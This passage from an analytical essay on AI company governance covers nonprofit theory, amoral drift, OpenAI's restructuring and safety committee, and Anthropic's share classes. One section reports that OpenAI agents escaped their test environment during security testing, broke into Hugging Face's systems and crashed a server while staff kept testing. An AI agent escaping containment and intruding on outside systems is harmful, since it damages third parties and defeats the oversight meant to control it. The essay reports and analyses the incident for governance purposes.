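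The financial part of the test is easier for Anthropic. Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 at an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion. It had $131 billion on hand, enough to cover those costs for almost nine quarters without revenue. The adjusted figure may leave out some costs, and Anthropic's computing commitments will increase its spending. But it could keep selling older models while it delayed a new one.

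Such reserves make it harder to defend a small saving as necessary for the mission. The $10 million a year saved by retiring the model in the earlier example would be less than 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's cash. A company in that position could make a better case by pointing to a shortage of hardware. Altman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI could not meet demand and had to limit use of its systems. When computing power is short, an old model occupies machines that could be serving other users.

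## The view that legal form matters less than money, staff and competition

Several corporate-law scholars think that both the critics and the companies put too much weight on intentions and charters. They argue that an AI developer depends on investors, scarce specialists and paying customers, who can push it towards profit under almost any legal structure. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market". The comparison is useful because the companies sell similar products under different legal forms. But it cannot show how Anthropic would have behaved without its trust, and Anthropic did not put revenue first in at least one conflict, when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

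The pressure on Anthropic comes from its dependence on investors, which has more to do with the computing power it has promised to buy than with its current losses. Lévesque cites an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which is less than 4% of revenue. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking shareholders for patience while it burns through billions.

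### Why nonprofits exist

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that some people prefer to buy from a nonprofit because they can't judge what they are getting, a problem he called contract failure. A donor who pays for meals in a distant famine doesn't see whether they arrive, and a family choosing a nursing home doesn't see how it is staffed at night. An owner could cut the night shift and keep the savings. A nonprofit's managers have less reason to do so, because they may not pay a surplus to themselves or anyone else who controls the organisation. Hansmann called this rule the nondistribution constraint. His argument doesn't depend on nonprofit managers being better people. The constraint also makes it harder to raise capital, because an organisation that can't distribute profit can't sell shares.

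If the bar on distributing profits is loosened, Hansmann's theory predicts that quality will slip where buyers can't see it. How far it slips depends on how much of the savings investors may keep. Under a cap on returns, they keep every dollar until they reach the cap, so below it they have the same incentive as investors in an ordinary company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calculates that a cap of 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI would not have limited Microsoft's profit until it reached $1.3 trillion. By Hansmann's reasoning, OpenAI's incentives changed more in 2019, when it first sold claims on its profits, than in 2025, when the caps were removed.

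Weiss (2026) also considers profit caps often ineffective, especially when an investor has strategic aims or can benefit indirectly. Microsoft, for example, also supplied OpenAI with computing power, so a cap on its investment returns did not stop it from gaining through its wider business. Weiss adds that unusual structures may deter the capital and talent that responsible AI development needs.

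Hansmann's theory fits AI products only in part. Users can check many of a chatbot's answers and switch to a rival if the answers are poor. But they can't see how thoroughly the company tested the model or which warnings its managers set aside, and the theory predicts that a for-profit company will be tempted to cut corners there. The theory applies less to people harmed by someone else's use of a model, because they never bought anything, and a nonprofit that cared only about its customers could also neglect these people.

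### Amoral drift

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed social commitments over time. Zingales later objected to the removal of OpenAI's profit caps. In their account, drift can happen even if most shareholders care about the public. Suppose a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price for a company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting a river. A woman with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She would give up $5,000 to save the river if the choice were hers alone, but her chance of deciding the outcome is one in a million, so she weighs the $1,000 against half a cent and sells. When ownership is widely spread, each shareholder's chance of deciding the outcome is close to zero, so nearly everyone sells. Directors who foresee this adopt the polluting policy themselves to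 keep their jobs. Many also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder who wants to prevent drift can write the commitment into the charter, keep extra votes, or install a board like that of a charitable foundation. All three take power away from shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of these remedies, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the greater threat to a young AI company comes from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who own equity and whom the company cannot do without. OpenAI's staff saw the company's valuation rise from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. Altman once said that losing Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". When the board dismissed him in November 2023, the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft,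 and he returned within days.

The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what moved OpenAI's staff. Employees who own valuable shares can also push a company to give up revenue. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it withdrew that promise, citing global competition for leadership in AI. Page and Brin held most of the votes throughout, so fear of a hostile takeover cannot explain the reversal. Competition is a more plausible explanation, and giving founders extra votes does not protect a company from it.

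Anthropic's listing makes the original theory relevant again, although the ways Hart and Zingales described for a company to drift towards profit are mostly closed there. A hostile bidder can't take control by winning over scattered shareholders while the founders hold most of the general vote. Directors with a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against others are also unlikely to believe that they must maximise the share price. Pay in shares, the need for new capital and competition still push the company towards profit.

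As one remedy, the chapter considers tying part of employees' pay to safety. Staff would receive more shares if the company met safety goals over three years, and fewer if accidents occurred. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a board whose own commitment to it was weakening could set easy targets, so the chapter suggests that an outside referee, such as Anthropic's trust, would be better. Three years may also be too short, since some dangers could take decades to appear.

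Another possibility is debt whose terms depend on whether the company keeps to its social goals. A company would not have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it met agreed social goals. "FLY paper" is cheap debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, so existing shareholders would lose money through dilution. Both require lenders willing to accept these terms, and few could lend on the scale of Anthropic's computing commitments.

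### Tallarita's conditions

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, shortly after Altman's return. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarises his lessons. He argued that a company serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. Its directors need independence and also some reason to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions or rewards tied to it. He wanted boards with more "cognitive distance", meaning a gap between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. The most promising private approach, in his view, is to make safety profitable, though "no corporate planner has come up with" a watertight defence against drift.

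In November 2026, Frazier and Tallarita discussed Anthropic's prospectus on a Lawfare podcast, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026). Frazier asked what would make a commitment to safety precautions last when it was in stark tension with profit, and they examined the trust and the unequal votes. By the standards Tallarita set in 2023, Anthropic does better at limiting investors than executives. The founders' votes protect the company from shareholders, but several founders are also executives. The main check on them is the trust, whose members have no shares to protect.

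The trustees aren't particularly rewarded for being firm either, and their mandate allows compromise. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley et al., 2023), written by lawyers who advised Anthropic, explains that trustees must ensure the company "combines its pursuit of profit" with its mission. A trustee who accepted a profitable but somewhat riskier release could therefore claim to be doing the job. Tallarita's condition that directors need positive reasons to pursue the social goal is the hardest for Anthropic to meet.

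### Companies owned by foundations

Denmark offers the best comparison for OpenAI's present structure, because foundations control several of the country's largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk's capital but about 77% of its votes. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen studied more than 100 such companies and found that those with more separation between the foundation's board and the company's management performed better financially. They suggest that this separation lets a foundation's directors behave like "virtual owners" who judge the managers from outside.

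This is a correlation, and it may arise because well-run foundations choose more separate boards. But the Danish companies show that a company can succeed commercially under nonprofit control. OpenAI's two boards largely overlap, so it has little of the separation that was associated with good results. The study's main limitation here is that it measured profit. A foundation that keeps its company profitable and gives the dividends to science may do a great deal of good without asking the company to sell less.

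In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed that its votes gave it real power over Novo Nordisk's board. The company had been losing ground in the market for obesity drugs, and the foundation wanted faster and more extensive changes to the board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's own chair took over. The OpenAI Foundation has a comparable power to replace directors. But the Danish foundation used its power to make the company more competitive, so we cannot tell from this episode whether a foundation would dismiss a board for pursuing profit too eagerly.

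A company's need for capital can lead its controlling foundation to loosen its ownership rules without giving up control, as happened at the brewer Carlsberg. Carlsberg's foundation once had to own a majority of the company's capital. In 2007 the foundation relaxed this rule but kept the requirement to hold a majority of the votes, which allowed Carlsberg to issue shares for a large acquisition the following year. OpenAI's nonprofit likewise kept control with a minority of the equity. Danish foundations, however, mostly own mature businesses that can fund much of their growth from earnings and do not have to raise tens of billions of dollars from investors every year or two.

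Law professors have also studied a case of open conflict between a company's owner and the people responsible for protecting its mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever, which controlled the business operations, sold the Israeli business to a local company in 2022, and sales continued. Unilever got its way, as one would expect on the third view, but only after a long public dispute.

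Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, use the Ben & Jerry's case to warn investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. They object that self-appointed people can decide how much of the investors' profit to sacrifice, whereas most scholars of mission drift fear that companies will give up the mission for money. They call the tension between these people and investors "potentially unmanageable". Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, counts only three companies that have ever had self-appointed guardians of a mission, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which is too few to support a general rule.

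### Hospitals and nursing homes

American health care provides much larger samples of nonprofit and for-profit organisations doing the same work. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. The change in death rates among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, did not differ detectably between the two groups.

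Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) gives this view its strongest support. Around 1990, California began to pay hospitals extra if they treated a large share of poor patients, which made some of these patients profitable. Duggan found that private nonprofit hospitals pursued the profitable patients as eagerly as for-profit hospitals did, and added much of the new money to their financial assets. Public hospitals responded far less, because local governments took back much of the extra revenue. The legal form of a private hospital therefore mattered less than whether the hospital could keep the money.

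In nursing homes, however, legal form does seem to be related to quality. Vikram Comondore and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies that compared the quality of care in nonprofit and for-profit homes. All the statistically significant comparisons favoured nonprofits in 40 studies and for-profits in three. When they pooled the studies that could be combined, they found that nonprofits had about 11% more or better-qualified staff and about 9% lower odds of pressure sores among residents. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the residents who choose each type of home.

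Atul Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied nursing homes bought by private equity funds, which usually aim to resell a company at a profit within several years. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, so the researchers used distance to separate the owner's effect from differences between patients. Among short-stay Medicare patients, private equity ownership raised mortality by about 11%. Most American nursing homes are for-profit anyway, so this result mainly reflects how hard an owner presses for returns, and only partly reflects legal form.

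These findings support Hansmann's view more than the claim that legal form is irrelevant. Doctors, insurers and accreditors monitor hospitals, and conversion made little measurable difference to patients' survival. Ownership mattered more in nursing homes, where residents are often too frail to complain or move. AI users are like hospital patients when they check a piece of code, but like nursing home residents when they rely on company safety tests they cannot see. The comparison fails for very large-scale harm, because a bad nursing home mainly endangers its own residents, while a dangerous model could hurt millions of people who have never used it.

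### Directors' discretion and founders' votes

Research on PBCs has mostly examined what their charters require, because few large companies have used the form for long. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2021) read the purpose statements of the most economically important PBCs and found most too vague to have legal force. Investors also seem to think the form costs them little. When the software company Veeva became the first listed company to convert to a PBC in 2021, about 99% of the votes cast were in favour. A company can also abandon the form, as xAI did. Fan and Nguyen group xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose structures reflected concerns about safety. Even a good comparison of PBCs with ordinary companies would be hard to interpret, because public-spirited founders are more likely to choose the form.

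Many American states allow directors to consider employees and communities when they sell a company. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Tallarita, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel examined more than 100 sales to private equity buyers under these laws. Directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for themselves and the executives, but obtained very little protection for anyone else. This suggests that allowing directors to consider the public changes little when nobody can force them to do so. The result does not fully apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose directors must balance interests. Directors who are selling their company also have less reason to care about its later reputation with staff and customers.

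Founder control could in principle free a company from all these pressures. Jay Ritter's favourable figures, cited earlier, covered only three years. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, covers American companies over a longer period. Companies with two classes of shares began with higher valuations than similar companies with one, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years of listing. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick (2010) found that companies with two classes were worth more when insiders owned a larger share of the profits and less when insiders held more of the votes. A likely reason is that a founder with many votes and few shares can make expensive mistakes, or take private benefits, mostly at other shareholders' expense.

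That reasoning applies equally to AI founders and is directly relevant to the personal-gain claim. But both studies measured value to investors. A founder who gave up $10 billion to avoid a dangerous release would look the same in this data as one who wasted $10 billion, so we cannot use the results to judge whether founder control is good for the public.

### The case for outside regulation

Scholars who expect drift usually conclude that governments must act. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* ends by advising citizens who take the risks seriously not to rely on companies' own governance. It quotes Tallarita's comparison with the extraordinary controls that governments apply to nuclear proliferation and biohazards. Board Agenda reports that Tallarita thinks good governance can help "in the transitional phase" but cannot replace public rules in the long term. Strine (2025), a former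 chief justice of Delaware, also puts external regulation before internal reform and warns against letting corporations undermine that regulation.

Regulation has a clear advantage over any charter because it can bind all competitors at once. If every company must run the same safety test, none loses customers to a rival by running it. That deals with the pressure Google cited when it dropped its promise on weapons, and with Anthropic's reluctance to slow down alone.

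Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, replies that corporate governance already regulates AI. He points out that Musk and Altman fought over OpenAI's future using the law of charitable purpose, directors' duties and corporate control, rather than taking their quarrel to Congress or the public. Regulators can require only what they can define and check, and they may never hear of a precaution that managers rejected. Company staff decide whether to run a test that no rule requires, whether a worrying result reaches the board, and how to divide computing power between safety research and new products.

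The nursing home studies support this reply. American nursing homes need licences and face regular inspections, which limit what owners can do, yet the type of owner still affected how many patients died. Hart and Zingales wanted companies to have social goals for a similar reason. They doubted that governments could make companies pay for every harm they cause.

Regulating AI's dangers would not help with much of the present dispute. A safety regulator has little reason to ask why a company retired a harmless model that some people relied on. Consumer law might secure longer notice or a refund, but probably not the model's return. That leaves such decisions to management, customers who can switch to a competitor, and whoever can overrule management.

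## Who can overrule management at OpenAI

Several bodies have the legal power to overrule Altman and his executives. The company's board can reverse any decision they make, and the OpenAI Foundation can replace that board. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. Most of these powers took their present form in October 2025. In 2023, when the nonprofit had fuller legal control, its directors dismissed Altman, but he returned as chief executive within days.

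### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders (OpenAI, 2017). In 2019 OpenAI created a company that capped investors' returns, at up to 100 times their money for the first investors. The nonprofit had what Not For Private Gain calls "management-level" control of this company, so the nonprofit's directors could in principle decide anything from a product's price to whether to release it. OpenAI also reserved artificial general intelligence for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so the nonprofit could have declined to sell such a system if OpenAI had built one. The 2025 restructuring ended that arrangement.

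### The dismissal of Altman in 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

Staff, investors and Microsoft put pressure on the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Reuters reported that investors were considering suing the board. Their case might have been weak, since investors had agreed in 2019 that the mission came before their returns. But the directors had no way to counter the staff's threat to leave, and without the staff the nonprofit would have controlled very little.

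The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI. In March 2024 it attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not to concern about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, and the directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back.

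Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a fuller explanation in 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Bret Taylor, who chairs the present board, responded that the review had concluded safety was not the reason. Both accounts could be true, because directors may lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells them about safety even if they don't think any particular product is dangerous.

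If the review is right, the episode was not simply a contest between safety and profit, although Weissman has described it that way. The directors weakened their position by explaining so little, and a board with a documented reason might have kept more employees on its side. Dismissal is also a board's most drastic power, and employees who would resign over it might well accept a month's delay to one model.

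### The plan to end nonprofit control

Six months after Altman's return, the board formed the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. The committee had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was still listed as a member when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, had joined the board and the committee. In September 2024 the board gave the committee authority to oversee safety in the development and release of models. Kolter became its chair, and Altman left it.

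That December, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have made this authority hard to use. Its business would have become a PBC that ran its own operations, while the nonprofit spent its money on health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have held shares, reportedly worth about $30 billion, but as a minority shareholder it could not have overruled management.

OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings had opened her review in October 2024.

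Management may also have had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. The newspaper noted that companies commonly use such rights to entrench founders. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal to the company, their power over the company's board would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Whether these rights restrain or protect management therefore depends on who holds them.

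The revised restructuring closed on 28 October 2025 and gave investors ordinary shares in place of capped returns.

### What ending the cap changed

The Foundation now receives a larger share of OpenAI's value if the company is modestly successful, and a smaller share if it is enormously successful. How much the share changes depends heavily on the size of the old caps, which OpenAI has never fully disclosed.

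This example assumes that the caps allowed investors and employees to receive a total of $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit held about 2% of the old company, a figure that Not For Private Gain takes from 2023 press reports. The old company pays everyone in proportion to their holdings until investors and employees reach their caps, and the nonprofit receives the rest. Under the new system, the Foundation receives 26% of everything. The example leaves out the warrant, taxes and any later sale of new shares.

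| Total paid to all holders | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion | $4 billion (2%) | $52 billion (26%) |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion (26%) | $350 billion (26%) |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion (80%) | $1.3 trillion (26%) |

If T is the total paid out and K is the sum of the caps, the nonprofit used to receive the larger of 0.02T and T − K. It now receives 0.26T. The two systems pay the nonprofit the same amount when T is about 1.35 times K. The nonprofit gains from the change if T is below that level and loses to the other shareholders if T is above it. If the caps had added up to only $300 billion, the nonprofit would begin to lose once the total passed about $405 billion.

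The warrant could reduce the loss in the largest outcomes, but in the $5 trillion case it would have to raise the Foundation's share from 26% to 80% to make up the whole difference. At the end of 2025, the Foundation had $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If those rights are the warrant, it was worth about a fifth as much as the shares the Foundation already held.

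The Foundation also gained an asset it could use sooner, because it can sell its shares to pay for grants. It began 2025 with about $14 million and a claim on profits that might never have arrived. But as OpenAI has grown, it has become more likely that the Foundation gave up a great deal. Investors recently valued the company at $1.25 trillion, and they must expect it to pay out more than that over time, because they discount money they expect years from now. With caps of $1 trillion, expected payouts would be near or above the level at which the Foundation would have done better to keep its old claim.

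Delaware and California both examined the exchange. Critics complained that nobody independent had confirmed it was fair. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it, which partly answers them, but her announcement does not give the bank's conclusion. California agreed not to object partly because OpenAI assured it that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit.

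### Ownership after dilution

The Foundation's 26% stake has shrunk because OpenAI has since sold new shares. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, assuming all of that money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a further round in November, which would reduce the stake to about 22.1%, worth some $276 billion. On the same assumptions, Microsoft's stake has fallen from roughly 27% to about 23%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 55%. OpenAI has not confirmed these figures, and shares issued to staff would lower the Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes further.

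Dilution does not affect the Foundation's control, because its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of stock, Class N. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the Foundation would keep that power even if it sold all its ordinary shares. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

Other shareholders can remove directors only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote, employees and investors other than Microsoft cannot reach two-thirds alone. With Microsoft they would have about 78%, enough to remove directors even if the Foundation voted against it. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, so these shareholders could not install their own board.

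### What the attorneys general obtained

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Jennings and Bonta used this authority to set conditions for not opposing the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these conditions most fully.

The strongest conditions concern safety. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission instead of applying the balancing duty. The company must also sign a contract giving the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over its actions in this area. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if a model's measured risk falls within the limits OpenAI has set.

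The remaining conditions protect the Foundation's power over the company's board. They also require the company to get the Foundation's written approval before it changes the mission, amends the governance guidelines, sells material assets or issues more Class N stock. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in the Foundation's rights.

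These terms have a better enforcer than the balancing duty, because an attorney general can go to court without owning shares. Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and a San Francisco court hears disputes over it. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California attorney general said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI uses charitable assets for their intended purpose. His office can question senior executives every quarter and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. Those meetings are private, so the public cannot tell how rigorous the questioning is.

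### How a release decision works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It covers dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and classes the most serious capabilities as High or Critical.

Staff first test the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides, so management has the initial authority to accept the remaining risk.

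Before a model is released, the Safety and Security Committee can ask for more information, require further safeguards or stop the release. The company's board can also reverse management's decision and must consider only the mission when it does. If the board refuses to act, the Foundation can replace the board's members. An attorney general who believed the Foundation's directors had neglected their duty could sue, but a court would probably act too slowly to prevent a particular release.

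The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that besides the two delays the committee formally requested, its questions had held up other models "many other times". He also said that management had not resisted. That could mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays were short and did OpenAI little harm. The testimony doesn't show which, and Not For Private Gain found no public account of which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

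OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows that management will also accept delays and extra computing under its own policy. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might have Critical abilities in cyberattack. It announced new safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, its first for any model, and said that release required stronger safeguards.

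The pause is evidence of restraint, but not of anyone overruling management, unless the committee demanded it in private. The policy was also incomplete when OpenAI needed it. *Not For Private Gain* objects that OpenAI had promised to specify safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework when Astra reached it.

A more serious failure occurred that summer, before any release decision, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during security tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise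 that its own models were behind the break-in.

The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could have required OpenAI to stop the tests. It could do so only if someone told it what was happening, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone did. The coalition considers the incident a possible breach of the mission-only rule. But staff can misjudge a danger without putting profit first, so proving a breach would require records of why they continued. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation. California's attorney general is also investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

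### Whether these powers reach ordinary product decisions

The special powers obtained in 2025 mostly do not cover a decision to retire a model for costing too much to serve. The mission-only rule and the committee's approval right apply to safety and security. Selling material assets is one of the actions that need the Foundation's written approval, but withdrawing a product is not.

| Who | Releasing a new model | Retiring a model to save money |
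| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive or delegate | Makes the first decision | Management decides |
| Company's board | Can reverse it, considering only the mission on safety | Can reverse it, balancing the mission, shareholders and people affected |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt the release | No power, unless safety or security is at issue |
| OpenAI Foundation | Can replace the company's directors | Can replace the company's directors |
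| Other shareholders | Can remove up to a third of directors a year, by a two-thirds vote | The same |
| Attorneys general | Can enforce the 2025 terms and the Foundation directors' duties | Can act only if the Foundation's directors breach their duties |

Only the company's board can therefore directly reverse such a retirement. The Foundation could replace the company's directors with people who would restore the model, but that would be an extreme step to take over one product, and nearly everyone voting on it would be a member of the board being replaced.

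If a model were unsafe, the committee could presumably require OpenAI to retire it as a safeguard, and the company's directors would have to ignore the money it earned. The committee would find it much harder to use the same power to keep a model available. Someone would have to argue that removing the model created a safety problem, for example because vulnerable users depended on it. The contract that defines the committee's rights is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that argument would succeed.

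This makes OpenAI's stated reason for retiring a model legally important. If OpenAI withdraws a model for safety, it is not allowed to consider the savings. If it withdraws the model as an ordinary product decision, it can consider them, but the committee has no say. Critics who want to show that money decided the matter should ask OpenAI which kind of decision it made and whether the committee considered it.

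The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Foundation an unusual right to free access to the company's models, developer interfaces and staff that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could perhaps use this right to keep a retired model running for a charitable research project, but the clause concerns support for the Foundation's own work and does not entitle the public to use the model.

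### The overlapping boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. When the Foundation considers overruling the company, most of the people voting will have taken part in the original decision or have colleagues who did. California requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, but training cannot make them independent of their own earlier judgment.

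OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who sit in on the company's decisions are better placed to object to them. Toner says the 2023 board did not know about a major product launch. A fully separate Foundation board might be more willing to intervene but less able to tell when it should.

The overlap matters more because some of the shared directors have other connections to OpenAI's business. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that six of the ten directors then serving had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who had joined that July, both run companies that are OpenAI customers, though being a customer does not make a director favour OpenAI's profits. OpenAI describes its directors other than Altman as independent. The California agreement lets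 the company's board judge whether a relationship compromises a director's independence, so directors in effect rule on their own colleagues.

Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only two directors of the OpenAI Foundation who don't also sit on the company's board. Kolter may not sit on it because he chairs the committee, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive. Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second director who isn't on the company's board. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI consistent with human interests. He also advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models.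 The Foundation says that in that job he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

*OpenAI Report Card* treats Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum, made for public relations after the Hugging Face incident. The timing fits that reading but does not make him less independent. His record suggests he would recognise a dangerous model and be willing to say so. He and Kolter give the committee two technically qualified members with no duty to the company's shareholders. This is an improvement on the 2024 committee, which included Altman and could only make recommendations.

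The two Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board are still in a weak position. The other nine can outvote them on any matter, including whether to replace the company's directors. Any other member of the committee must also sit on the company's board, because all the other Foundation directors do. The committee may also lack the staff to check what management tells it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on overseeing the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

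The Foundation could fix the staffing problem without new powers, since the company must already provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. Kolter and Christiano could press for that. They also have influence that doesn't depend on votes, because both see how the company's board reaches its decisions and either could resign in protest, which would help the attorneys general decide what to investigate.

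## Who can overrule management at Anthropic and at founder-controlled companies

OpenAI gives one foundation the power to choose its board, while Anthropic divides that power between two groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the seven co-founders control the general shareholder vote that elects the other three. The outcome of a dispute therefore depends on which group has the power to decide each step. No comparable outside body elects directors at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

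### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, the day before they began trading (Anthropic, 2026). By the time the sale closed, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that the underwriting banks took (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the buyers in the separate private sale were seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity.

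What these buyers can decide depends on which of five classes of shares they hold, as Anthropic sets out in its registration statement.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, employees, co-founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
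| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few specified matters only |

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, but all their shares are Class N, so neither can use them to elect directors. The shares sold to the public carry a little under 5% of the general vote, if Anthropic has about 18 billion shares and about a third are Class N. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that values the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, which implies that share count.

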